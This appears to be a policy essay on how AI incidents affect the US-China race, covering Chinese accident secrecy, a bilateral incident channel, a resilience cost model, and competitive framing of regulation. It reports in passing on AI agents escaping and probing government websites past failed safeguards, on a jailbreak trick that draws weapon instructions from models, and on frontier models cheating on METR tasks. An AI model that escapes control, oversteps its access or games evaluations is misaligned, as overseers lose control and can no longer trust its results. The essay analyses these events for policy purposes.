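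But none of the steps pauses training. Most of them delay or restrict what users get, so they could widen the gap between public models while barely slowing Chinese research. Better reports don't guarantee better safeguards. In December 2025, China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* described how a simple, three-year-old trick still got DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models to give instructions for making weapons and poisons, despite China's extensive regulation of AI.

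China therefore lost some time to safety work in the second half of 2026, but probably less than OpenAI did. The third premise seems to hold for that year's near misses, although the two countries' delays differed by only weeks.

### If the accident happened in China

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023), a Foreign Affairs essay by CNAS researchers, had earlier argued that an AI disaster was more likely in China. It blames "disaster amnesia": the Chinese government suppresses news of accidents to protect itself from criticism, so the public can't demand reform and companies face few consequences for carelessness. People who rarely hear about technological failures also become unusually optimistic about technology. In a survey the essay cites, nearly four in five people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.

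Secrecy also makes an accident worse once it has begun. Local officials risk their jobs by reporting bad news, so they hide it while the problem is still small. Drexel and Kelley's examples include the SARS outbreak of 2002, which the Chinese government covered up for about four months. The virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774.

The same account implies that a Chinese accident would cause little backlash. If people don't hear about a disaster, they can't turn against the industry that caused it, and the laboratory can return to work. Drexel and Kelley don't pursue this because they are concerned with the harm, not China's place in the race. The nuclear record after Chernobyl weakly supports the idea.

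One of Drexel and Kelley's own examples fits neither view very well. In July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Officials buried part of the wreckage at the site, but angry posts spread across Chinese social media faster than censors could remove them. Within three weeks the government had lowered train speeds and suspended approval of new railway projects, and the high-speed programme lost perhaps a year. Drexel and Kelley say that reforms after scandals like this one had little effect on public safety. Yet China's high-speed network grew from less than 10,000 kilometres at the end of 2012 to about 48,000 at the end of 2024 without another collision on that scale.

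Drexel and Kelley could answer that censorship has become much stricter since 2011, but a more recent accident involving automated driving suggests that it still has limits. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed into a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three students. The car's driver-assistance system had been in control at 116 kilometres an hour. Xiaomi said the system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and the car hit the barrier a few seconds later.

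Chinese media covered the crash widely. At a meeting on 16 April, the industry ministry told car industry representatives to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving". It also tightened control over software updates sent to cars already on the road. In September it proposed mandatory safety standards for driver assistance, and in December it allowed two carmakers to start limited trials of more highly automated cars. The crash seemed to deter few buyers. When Xiaomi launched its next model in June, it took more than 280,000 orders in an hour.

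Chinese regulators can thus respond quickly to a fatal accident without stopping the industry. But an agent that escaped inside a company's own network would be much easier to hide than a crash on a public road, which has witnesses and victims' families.

Whether hiding the accident would protect China's position depends on how likely it is to happen again. Suppose, to use invented figures, that disclosure leads to a three-month halt while companies fix the fault. If the government hides the accident, nobody stops, but other laboratories don't learn about the fault. Say there is then a 40 per cent chance of a second accident, too big to hide, that stops work for ten months. Hiding the first accident would delay work by four months on average, one more than disclosing it. With these figures, secrecy saves time only if the chance of a second accident is below 30 per cent.

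The Party could also halt an industry without any public pressure. Between July 2021 and April 2022, Chinese regulators approved no new video games. Thorbecke points out that Beijing has little reason to tolerate autonomous systems that threaten the Party's control, whatever officials say about American fearmongering. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI in hostile hands could endanger political and ideological security. A Chinese agent that broke into a ministry or published censored material might therefore lead to a longer halt than one that caused a deadly factory accident.

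Such a halt would probably be more one-sided than an American one, because American companies gain much less from drafting. If Chinese laboratories stopped for four months and American laboratories carried on, an American lead of 6.5 months would grow to 10.5. The American government would be unlikely to slow its own companies in response, because each government treats danger from the other's AI as a reason to keep going. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

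### The incident channel and the Shenzhen talks

The US and Chinese governments agreed in 2026 to tell each other about some incidents. In May, they confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Bessent proposed a notification system to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The visit ended on 25 September with an agreement to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

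ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House version covers "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese version covers "AI incidents". VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* points out that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. Trump said that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI, and that the United States wouldn't share its advances while it was ahead.

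How much the two countries would report depends on how an incident is defined. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The United States would have had several incidents to report in 2026 by Triolo's standard, but probably none by Chan's.

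Triolo adds that both governments first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise they may have nothing to pass on. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and developers covered by California's law report to the state, not to the federal officials who would deal with Beijing. China would face the same problem if companies or local officials kept an accident to themselves.

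Even a well-designed channel works only if the other side answers. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised in the September agreement to work faster on military crisis communications.

The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, added few details. Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI shouldn't act on its own in major military operations. This goes further than a statement of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement concerns deliberate military use, and would not have prevented any of the year's escapes. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. China's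 official summary had one line on AI, which called for more communication, protection against security risks and human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

Notifying a rival could spread a shock more evenly if the warning convinced the rival that its own systems had the same fault. If a detailed warning persuaded Chinese companies to spend a month checking their agents, an American halt would shrink the lead by a month less. But a convincing warning would need technical details, and Trump might regard providing them as sharing an advance. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

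A warning could also reduce China's losses by letting Chinese network operators block an American agent before it did any damage. That would be a very good reason to give the warning, but the United States would then bear a larger share of the setback.

The channel would have added little to what Chinese developers could already read about the American incidents of 2026. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all published reports on the Hugging Face attack. An official message might even have been less persuasive than those reports, given how Beijing received Amodei's warning. Thorbecke prefers that companies and researchers exchange information directly.

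The channel could be much more useful after an accident in China that the press there couldn't report, because American laboratories might then learn of a fault in time to check their own systems. But Beijing could pass on only what it knew. Drexel and Kelley recount that in the 1990s, local officials spent years suppressing evidence that contaminated blood was spreading HIV, and that many of them were later promoted.

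## Whether managing incidents better can win the longer contest

Counting the months each country loses to an incident makes sense if one accident interrupts an otherwise steady race, but less sense if accidents become routine. Both countries would then suffer harm every year, and the one that suffered less might benefit more from AI overall, even if it got advanced AI later. Jackson makes this case in his July 2026 RAND paper. He thinks countries should judge AI by its net benefit over many years, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If he is right, a country that loses its lead can regain its position by limiting damage better than its rival.

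### Why accidents might become routine

In Perrow's theory of normal accidents, small failures can combine in ways no designer imagined, which he called interactive complexity. For example, one fault starts a fire while another silences the fire alarm. A second alarm might help, but it is also one more part that can fail together with the others. Interactive complexity is most dangerous in a tightly coupled system, where processes run fast, are hard to stop and leave no slack. A university is complex too, but an error there seldom spreads, because people have time to notice it and other ways to get the work done.

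Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more likely, because they act faster than people can check them and companies are adding them to already complex systems. He also thinks an accident may start without a second failure, when an agent follows seemingly clear instructions and does something unexpected. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that agents that rely on one another can spread an error by trusting each other's harmful actions. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, almost a quarter of the firms using AI were making at least moderate use of agents, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing them.

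The OpenAI escape of 20 September was a little like the accidents Perrow describes, because two safeguards failed in turn. But the system had enough slack for someone to stop the run by hand.

The theory doesn't show that AI accidents will be frequent or expensive. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the design of such a system makes them inevitable, but an inevitable accident can still be rare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies the theory to a particular use of AI has to explain which parts interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a more hopeful approach called systems safety. Engineers who use it accept that accidents happen even when every component works, so they look for dangerous states of the whole system and either design them out or add controls that return the system to normal operation.

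Companies may not do this work if their early accidents are mild. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI the idea, from a study of the Challenger disaster, that people come to accept breaking safety rules after doing so has ended well often enough. A long run of near misses could then make a serious accident more likely.

### The sprint and the marathon

Jeffrey Ding's 2025 RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, argued that the United States was preparing for the wrong race. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon", in which countries spread AI through their economies over decades with no obvious finish line. Many people in national security instead imagine a sprint to AGI that one country will win within a few years.

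He bases this on earlier technologies that changed whole economies. In an interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he says that electricity took four decades after the first electric dynamo to raise American productivity, because other inventions such as the steam turbine had to come first. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States put it to wider use.

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the US Senate that China was much better at inventing than at spreading inventions. He divided the indicators in a 2020 global index into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. This suggests that the United States would also win the longer contest, but the evidence is old. In the same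 testimony, he repeated his view that Chinese language models were years behind. They are now about seven months behind, and China leads the world in installing industrial robots.

Ding also told the senators that the country that pioneers a technology has an advantage in adopting it widely, and that his argument is mainly about economic growth and applies less to military power. Both points give a country that loses its lead because of an accident less reason to rely on winning the longer contest.

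Jackson puts the two races in sequence. The sprint ends when somebody builds AI advanced enough to be worth far more than earlier systems, and the marathon of adoption starts there. Ding's national strategy covers what a country needs in order to spread AI, and Jackson adds the accidents that widespread use would bring. He describes four possible futures, all with large benefits but with different costs:

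- Significant net benefit. Incidents are mostly small and local, and large ones are rare. Judging by the incidents so far, he thinks this is probably the best case.
- Small net benefit. Incidents are larger or more frequent, and their costs come close to the benefits. Some of the damage may spread beyond the firms or countries that caused it.
- Small net cost. Major disruption is fairly common and spreads through whole industries or countries, so that AI costs slightly more than it brings in.
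- Significant net cost. Damage is nearly catastrophic, though short of human extinction, and countries suffer again and again from incidents that others caused.

These are worldwide totals, so one country can do much better than another in the same future. The costs also include crime committed with AI and unrest over lost jobs, so accidents alone don't have to offset the benefits.

### A follower with slightly lower costs

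Jackson illustrates his claim with a graph that has no numbers on it. In his example, the country that loses the sprint gets advanced AI later than the winner, but its costs are 5 per cent lower. He holds both countries' costs constant.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the costs. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the follower starts three years after the winner. If incidents cost the winner 95 a year, it gains 5 a year and has accumulated 15 when the follower starts. The follower's costs are 90.25 a year, so it gains 9.75. It closes the gap by 4.75 a year and passes the winner about 6.2 years after the winner started.

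| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net gain per year | Follower's net gain per year | When the follower passes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 243 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | After 18 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After 6.2 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start |

In general, if B is the yearly benefit, C the winner's yearly cost, r the share of that cost which the follower avoids and d the delay in years, the follower passes the winner after

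d + d(B − C)/(rC) years

The winner's head start is worth d(B − C), and the follower makes up rC of it each year. Higher costs (C) help the follower both by shrinking the head start and by increasing the amount it saves through better management.

The argument therefore holds only if incidents cost nearly as much as AI brings in. With a 5 per cent advantage and a three-year delay, the follower passes the winner within ten years only if costs are at least 90 per cent of benefits. If AI added 1 per cent to America's annual output of about $30 trillion, incidents would have to cost the country about $270 billion a year. That is about the cost of one CrowdStrike outage every week, and far more than the incidents of 2026 cost.

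A bigger advantage or a shorter delay makes overtaking easier. If the follower could avoid half the winner's costs, it would need 27 years to overtake when those costs were 20 and nine years when they were 50. The time needed is proportional to the delay. With a delay of 6.5 months, roughly the present American lead, a follower with a 5 per cent advantage would need 44 years to overtake at costs of 20 and about 11 years at costs of 50. Managing incidents better could matter within about a decade in a close race, but only if AI were far more harmful than it has been.

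When costs exceed benefits, as in the last two rows, the winner loses money, so the follower is ahead even before it adopts AI. The follower's 5 per cent advantage then determines only whether adopting AI is worthwhile. At costs of 102 it is, but at costs of 150 the follower would be better off not adopting it.

The winner would presumably want to stop too, so the example needs a reason for it to continue. To provide one, Jackson assumes that the benefits of AI go mostly to whoever adopts it, while the damage spreads more widely. A firm that profits from an agent will keep it running if other firms bear most of the damage from its accidents, even if the country as a whole loses.

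### Access, learning and the value of arriving first

The example also assumes that the follower eventually gets AI as useful as the winner's. Jackson expects any monopoly to erode because everyone else has a strong incentive to acquire the technology. Lawfare likewise argues that competitors rapidly copy and distil AI knowledge and that few network effects protect the first company. But a country also needs enough chips to run its models. If a shortage reduced the follower's benefit from 100 to 95 and the winner's costs were 95, the follower would gain 4.75 a year and never catch up with the winner, which would gain 5.

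The assumption that costs stay constant favours the follower even more. Suppose that costs fall by 10 per cent a year in both countries as people learn to use AI safely. The winner's costs are 95 in its first year, and the follower's are always 5 per cent lower than the winner's. By the time the follower starts, the winner has gained about 43. In the follower's first year, it gains 3.5 more than the winner, but this yearly advantage shrinks along with the costs and adds up to only about 35 over time, so the follower never catches up. Jackson himself says one would hope the risks decline over time.

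He also expects late adopters to learn from the winner's mistakes without having to make them, much as Boeing learned from the Comet crashes. But the winner learns from those mistakes too. A late adopter narrows the gap only if it applies the lessons better, and the Boeing example gives no reason to expect that it would. If China is the late adopter, its companies would also find it harder to learn from their own accidents, because Chinese officials tend to hide them.

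Arriving first could be worth more than a few years of benefits. If it brought the lasting dominance discussed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), the longer contest would hardly matter. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) argues that the United States should make an all-out effort if AGI is imminent and build much less if AI turns out to be another dot-com bubble. Jackson sets aside futures in which the winner gains a massive advantage at no cost, though he doesn't deny that they could happen. He presents resilience as a hedge in case the contest lasts longer.

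Even an ordinary return on the early gains could keep the winner ahead. With costs of 20, the winner is 240 ahead when the follower starts. A return of about 0.4 per cent a year on that lead would cancel out the follower's yearly advantage of 1. With costs of 95, the lead is only 15 and the follower's yearly advantage is larger, so the winner would need a return of about 32 per cent. If both countries could earn 5 per cent a year on their gains, the follower would catch up only if costs were more than about three-quarters of benefits.

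The winner may also have debts. American investment in advanced AI has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Jackson notes that a country that stayed out of the sprint would have far less to repay. If the winner had spent 240 more than the follower on development, the two would be level when the follower started, even at costs of 20. The winner's debts may be a better reason to expect a follower to win than the follower's skill in handling accidents. But China has been sprinting too, and much American spending has gone on data centres that can also run the finished models.

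### Damage that reaches the follower

In the example, the follower also loses nothing while it waits. Suppose instead that the winner's costs are 95 and its accidents do damage worth another 9.5 a year in the follower's country. The follower has then lost 28.5 by the time it starts. If the damage from abroad stops then, the follower takes 12.2 years to pass the winner instead of 6.2. If the damage continues and the follower's own accidents do damage only at home, the follower gains only 0.25 a year and never catches up.

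Jackson acknowledges the debt in a note, saying that a follower in a world of small net costs might need a very long time to get back above zero but would still be doing better than the winner. With costs of 102 and a tenth as much damage abroad during the three-year wait, however, the follower is further below zero than the winner for nearly eight years and does better only after that.

He answers more broadly that damage from abroad makes resilience more valuable, because good defences also protect a country from accidents elsewhere. This is a sound reason to invest in defences, and it applies equally to a leader and to a country with no AI industry. But reducing its losses does not necessarily help a country overtake its rivals.

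### National strategies and the price of resilience

Jackson looked at how American, Chinese and European strategies treat the ability to manage AI risk, and found that none treats it as a source of national advantage in the sense he means:

- The American AI Action Plan of 2025 expects advantage to come from fast development and deployment. It includes work on incident response and cybersecurity, but the main safety task it presents as a way to lead is testing frontier models for national security risks.
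- China's 15th Five-Year Plan calls for a system to manage risk throughout an AI system's life, and its AI+ policy adds monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Neither document presents these as ways to get ahead.
- The European Commission gives safety a large role through the AI Act, but doesn't aim at an advantage over other countries.

This finding is about what governments say, but a good emergency service benefits a country however its strategy describes that service. In a RAND podcast (2026), Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, similarly suggests that the countries best able to handle AI's social shocks may be the ones that thrive.

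Jackson's proposals mostly concern how people use AI rather than how companies build it. Firms would limit what their agents can access and how fast they can act, so that a faulty purchasing agent couldn't place thousands of orders in an hour. Data centres would be able to shut down one customer's system without cutting off everyone else's. Power and communications companies would keep manual controls working, and local officials would decide in advance who may disconnect a dangerous system. At the national level, he suggests help for displaced workers, a channel for the public to report misbehaving AI, and insurance with government support for the largest losses.

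Few of these measures would delay a training run, so they largely avoid trading a country's lead for safety and are easier to defend on competitive grounds than months of testing. They also work before anyone knows whether an accident, a criminal or a foreign government caused the damage.

The example leaves out the cost of resilience. Jackson says that backup systems cost money to maintain and run less efficiently. He adds that some of the most valuable uses of AI depend on speed and tight coupling, so a country that builds in more slack gives up some of the benefit. Measures that cost the follower more than 4.75 a year would cancel its advantage if the winner's costs are 95, and the limit falls to 1 if those costs are 20.

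Individual firms may also underinvest, because a careless firm can harm a careful one that shares its network or suppliers. Jackson takes this worry from the debate after the 11 September 2001 attacks about protecting infrastructure, when scholars suggested that businesses form coalitions to reduce shared risks. He thinks regional or national governments could lead the effort instead.

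## How competitive framing shapes policy before and after an incident

Whether governments lead such an effort depends partly on how they see AI policy. Many use competitive framing, presenting AI policy as a contest the country must win against a rival. A minister who thinks this way may see a safety rule as a delay or as protection for the country's lead.

### Speed and risk in national plans

The White House's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its introduction compares the AI race to the space race, which the United States won despite the Apollo 1 fire.

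In its AI plan, the White House wanted agencies to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related money. It also wanted to encourage a "try-first" culture in American industry and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under President Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of staff comments on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri suspects that the threat to state funding was a substitute for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress had just removed from a budget bill. He also warns that talk of "dominance" will worry the allies whom the White House wants to build on American technology.

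The plan also deals with risk. Judging by their titles, about a quarter of its 30 sections concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that people can't control. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* reports that the White House justified research on controlling AI by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes proposals for better incident response and for testing frontier models for national security risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the incident-response section because such preparation doesn't directly burden innovation. These measures are compatible with a race because none would require a model to pass a test before a company could release it.

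Similar language is common in China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology, but also warned the Politburo of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023, but kept security assessments and censorship. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, acknowledges that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial, because the government deliberates in private.

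The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 commits the European Union to becoming "a global leader" in AI. British ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill partly because they feared that strict rules would scare off investment, a concern that had little to do with a hostile power. A government can evidently delay safety rules for competitive reasons even if it has no hope of leading the race.

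### Race talk and a real race

How much politicians talk about an AI race can differ from how much countries are actually racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, therefore consider the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including the incentive to cut corners. They accept that the talk reflects real changes, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

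After an accident, the halt that politicians will tolerate depends on how close they believe the race is, even though the real race determines how many months a rival gains. Suppose the American lead is seven months and investigators ask for a one-month halt. The halt would reduce the lead by at most a seventh, but a senator who thinks China is only two months behind will believe it reduces the lead by half.

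American AI companies helped spread the idea of a race. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to Abiri. It added that burdensome state rules could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models, and Anthropic supported the effort to strengthen "America's dominance". By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, and Trump was opposing one with much the same argument the companies had made.

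Competitive language doesn't always predict what officials do. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, even though the White House had wanted to rein in the agency's earlier investigations.

### Winning first and regulating later

Abiri argues against a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country drops safety rules to win the race and plans to write them afterwards. He thinks this makes sense only if a lead lasts, if safety rules slow the country down enough to matter, and if arriving first improves the country's safety more than hasty deployment harms it.

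Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index to show that leads don't last. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of anonymous models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers changing jobs.

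Measured in months, however, the gap was about as wide in late 2026 as it had been on average since 2023. Abiri's conclusion holds in a weaker form. The United States can stay ahead, but it has each new capability to itself for only about seven months, so it never reaches a point where it has won and can safely start writing rules. If companies tested each model for a month while they developed the next one, that period would shrink to about six months.

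Abiri's evidence that rules needn't cause much delay comes mostly from other industries. In a British scheme that let financial companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, approval took 40 per cent less time than usual. American regulators took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 reform, and 9.9 months in the decade after 2012. He also gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

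Most of Abiri's examples compare good rules with bad ones, but supporters of deregulation want to compare rules with no rules. A wait of 9.9 months would be longer than the American lead, although research could continue in the meantime. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating both Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD, which suggests that good rules can strengthen an industry without determining which country leads it. Alexander's estimate that light testing rules would shorten the lead by about three days supports Abiri's argument better than any of his own examples.

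Chinese AI companies also have to follow rules, which weakens the argument that regulation would bind only American ones. David Sacks made that argument in January 2025, when he wrote that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung" American companies and that China would obviously not do the same to its own. By then, Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Regulators mostly cleared later Chinese models in weeks.

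The hardest of the three questions is whether arriving first makes a country safer. Abiri expects the main dangers to be cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. He argues that at each stage, a country that removes its safeguards creates dangerous abilities that soon spread to its enemies.

Supporters of speed reply that if democracies slow down, an authoritarian state may build AGI first and use it for surveillance and repression. Abiri answers that being first does little to help a country that then loses control of the technology, since other states can copy a model and remove its safeguards. One of his examples, that Llama 3 leaked within days, is wrong. Meta published that model itself, and the model that leaked was the first LLaMA, in 2023.

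Even a short Chinese lead could do harm. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had a model that could find unknown flaws in the software of American power companies, and American laboratories needed seven months to build one as good. During those months, attackers could find flaws faster than defenders could. This is a good reason for the United States to stay ahead, but it doesn't show that dropping any particular safety rule would keep it ahead.

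Another argument for speed is that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to control them. Abiri points out that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still can't fix them, though this doesn't show that access is useless. His stronger point is that rules can allow research to continue under safeguards. For example, after their 1975 conference at Asilomar, biologists working with recombinant DNA replaced a voluntary moratorium with containment rules.

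The CNAS argument and the policy that Abiri attacks both assume that a lead in AI can last. If leads never last, a country gains little from deregulation, and an accident doesn't set it back for long. Fear of losing the race is then a weak reason for precaution. Abiri doesn't need that reason, because he argues for rules mainly on the basis of the harm AI could do.

### Washington's response to the 2026 incidents

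On 26 September 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' behaviour on government websites, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That week, he had agreed with Xi to share information about AI dangers.

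Trump didn't say who "they" were. He treated concern about escaped agents as an attack on the American lead, which lets a listener dismiss the concern without asking whether the agents are dangerous. The argument is also odd on competitive grounds, since Amodei thinks a country needs a large lead to slow down safely. If the United States really was far ahead, it could keep its lead despite OpenAI's pause.

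Three days later, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord, the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore its auditor and release a model without breaking the law.

Trump repeated his position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Daily Sabah reports that he called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk". During the summer, Xi had asked for more laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems.

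It is hard to tell how much of the American position comes from rivalry with China. Trump also opposes regulation in industries where China is no threat. The White House plan quotes Vice President Vance's objections that heavy rules would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Both objections would apply even if China had no AI industry.

Concern about rivals can also lead to strict regulation. In June, the government forced Anthropic to take its best models offline with an order against foreign users. A government preoccupied with rivals may accept severe restrictions on who can use a model while resisting much milder rules on how companies build it.

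### How large a lead would be enough

Qian argues that no American lead may ever feel large enough for the country to slow down, and Trump's remark seems to support her. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with a slowdown, but judging by the policies aimed at China, they simply wanted a larger lead. She predicts that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

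She calls the worries behind this the "but China" bundle. Some concern what goes into AI, namely talent, electricity and data. Others concern commercial success, open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. Someone who hears that Chinese models are months behind can always answer that China is ahead in one of these. Qian thinks many such claims mistake China's ambitions for achievements, and she gives figures on the inputs:

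- Talent. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do.
- Electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but less per person, and industry uses almost two-thirds of it. More power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.
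- Data. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. The later stages of training also need specialised material, and China's industry for producing it is at a much earlier stage than the American one.

These figures are good evidence against the fear that China will suddenly overtake the United States at the frontier. They don't resolve concerns about adoption and foreign markets, which are also part of a country's position and where China does well. But delaying an American model for a safety test wouldn't help a Chinese factory install robots, so those concerns are a poor reason to skip the test.

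Qian's suspicion that no lead would ever be enough is harder to prove. People who can't say how large a lead they need might still be satisfied once they felt safe. Amodei also wants a larger lead, but Anthropic postponed training its next model without waiting for one. A fair test would be to ask supporters of "get ahead first" to commit in advance to a rule, such as spending half of any lead beyond nine months on safety testing. A 13-month lead would require two months of testing. Anyone who then asked to raise the threshold would confirm Qian's suspicion.

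### Precaution as a way to win

CNAS has both criticised competitive framing and used it. Its *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the story of an "AI arms race" reflects a mistaken view of AI's risks and creates new ones. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, also written for CNAS six years later, Egan and colleagues describe risk management as a way to keep America in the lead, "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it".

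They want the government to know what new models can do, change its rules quickly and contain the damage when something goes wrong. They propose protecting whistleblowers, reviewing every incident and preparing a plan to make safety tests and information-sharing compulsory if voluntary agreements fail. Most of this would take no time from developers. Their recommendation to discuss incident response with adversaries too goes beyond competition.

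The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) made a similar case four months before the Action Plan, arguing that public trust in AI's safety would help the United States keep its edge, and that haste would lead to mishaps and a backlash against technology companies like the one in 2018. It predicted that Trump's policy would probably resemble Biden's. The Action Plan did include testing and incident response, but the White House boasted of having repealed Biden's "dangerous actions" on Trump's first day in office. The competitive case for safety may have helped persuade the White House to adopt the less demanding precautions, although it could have adopted them for other reasons.

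Competitive framing hasn't brought in much money for government testing of AI models. In July 2026 CNAS put the yearly budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, at about $10 million, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. Leading American companies were expecting to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, about 70,000 times CAISI's budget. CNAS and two other think tanks were asking for between $59 million and $100 million for CAISI.

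That article, which Scanlon and Egan wrote after the attack on Hugging Face, does not mention China. They argue that AI companies can't reliably control their own models, citing METR's finding that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. They blame a race for market share among American companies. They want government oversight to cover models that companies use only internally, and they want the authorities to confirm that companies can work together on controlling AI without breaking competition law. A real incident may have made the appeal to rivalry less necessary, but Congress had enacted neither version of the CNAS programme by the end of November.

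Competitive framing is probably most useful for persuading officials who care more about China than about safety. The public hardly needs it, since most Americans already tell pollsters that they value safe development more than staying ahead. Its drawback is that officials learn to judge each precaution by how many months of lead it preserves, so they may reject a long test even if it would save lives.

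The framing also does harm abroad. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay showed that an argument that makes safety attractive in Washington can convince Beijing that the danger is a pretext. Chinese companies would then have less reason to slow down after an American accident, so the United States would bear more of the setback alone. This harm may be worth accepting to secure precautions at home that require little sacrifice, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agreement with China.

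### How officials weigh a rival in a crisis

In an emergency, officials might have to choose within hours between stopping a dangerous system and keeping up with a rival. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) urge the government to plan for such crises now. They point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises in which officials and AI companies practise responding together.

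Such exercises have produced little published evidence on how much officials worry about China while an AI system is out of control. Abiri cites a 2017 Harvard report on a comparable choice in the American nuclear programme. The programme's leaders tested thermonuclear weapons even though they were not confident about the effect on the atmosphere and had not imagined the danger of fallout. According to the report, they were more concerned that deterrence would fail. In an AI emergency, officials might be more careful because the damage would already be visible.

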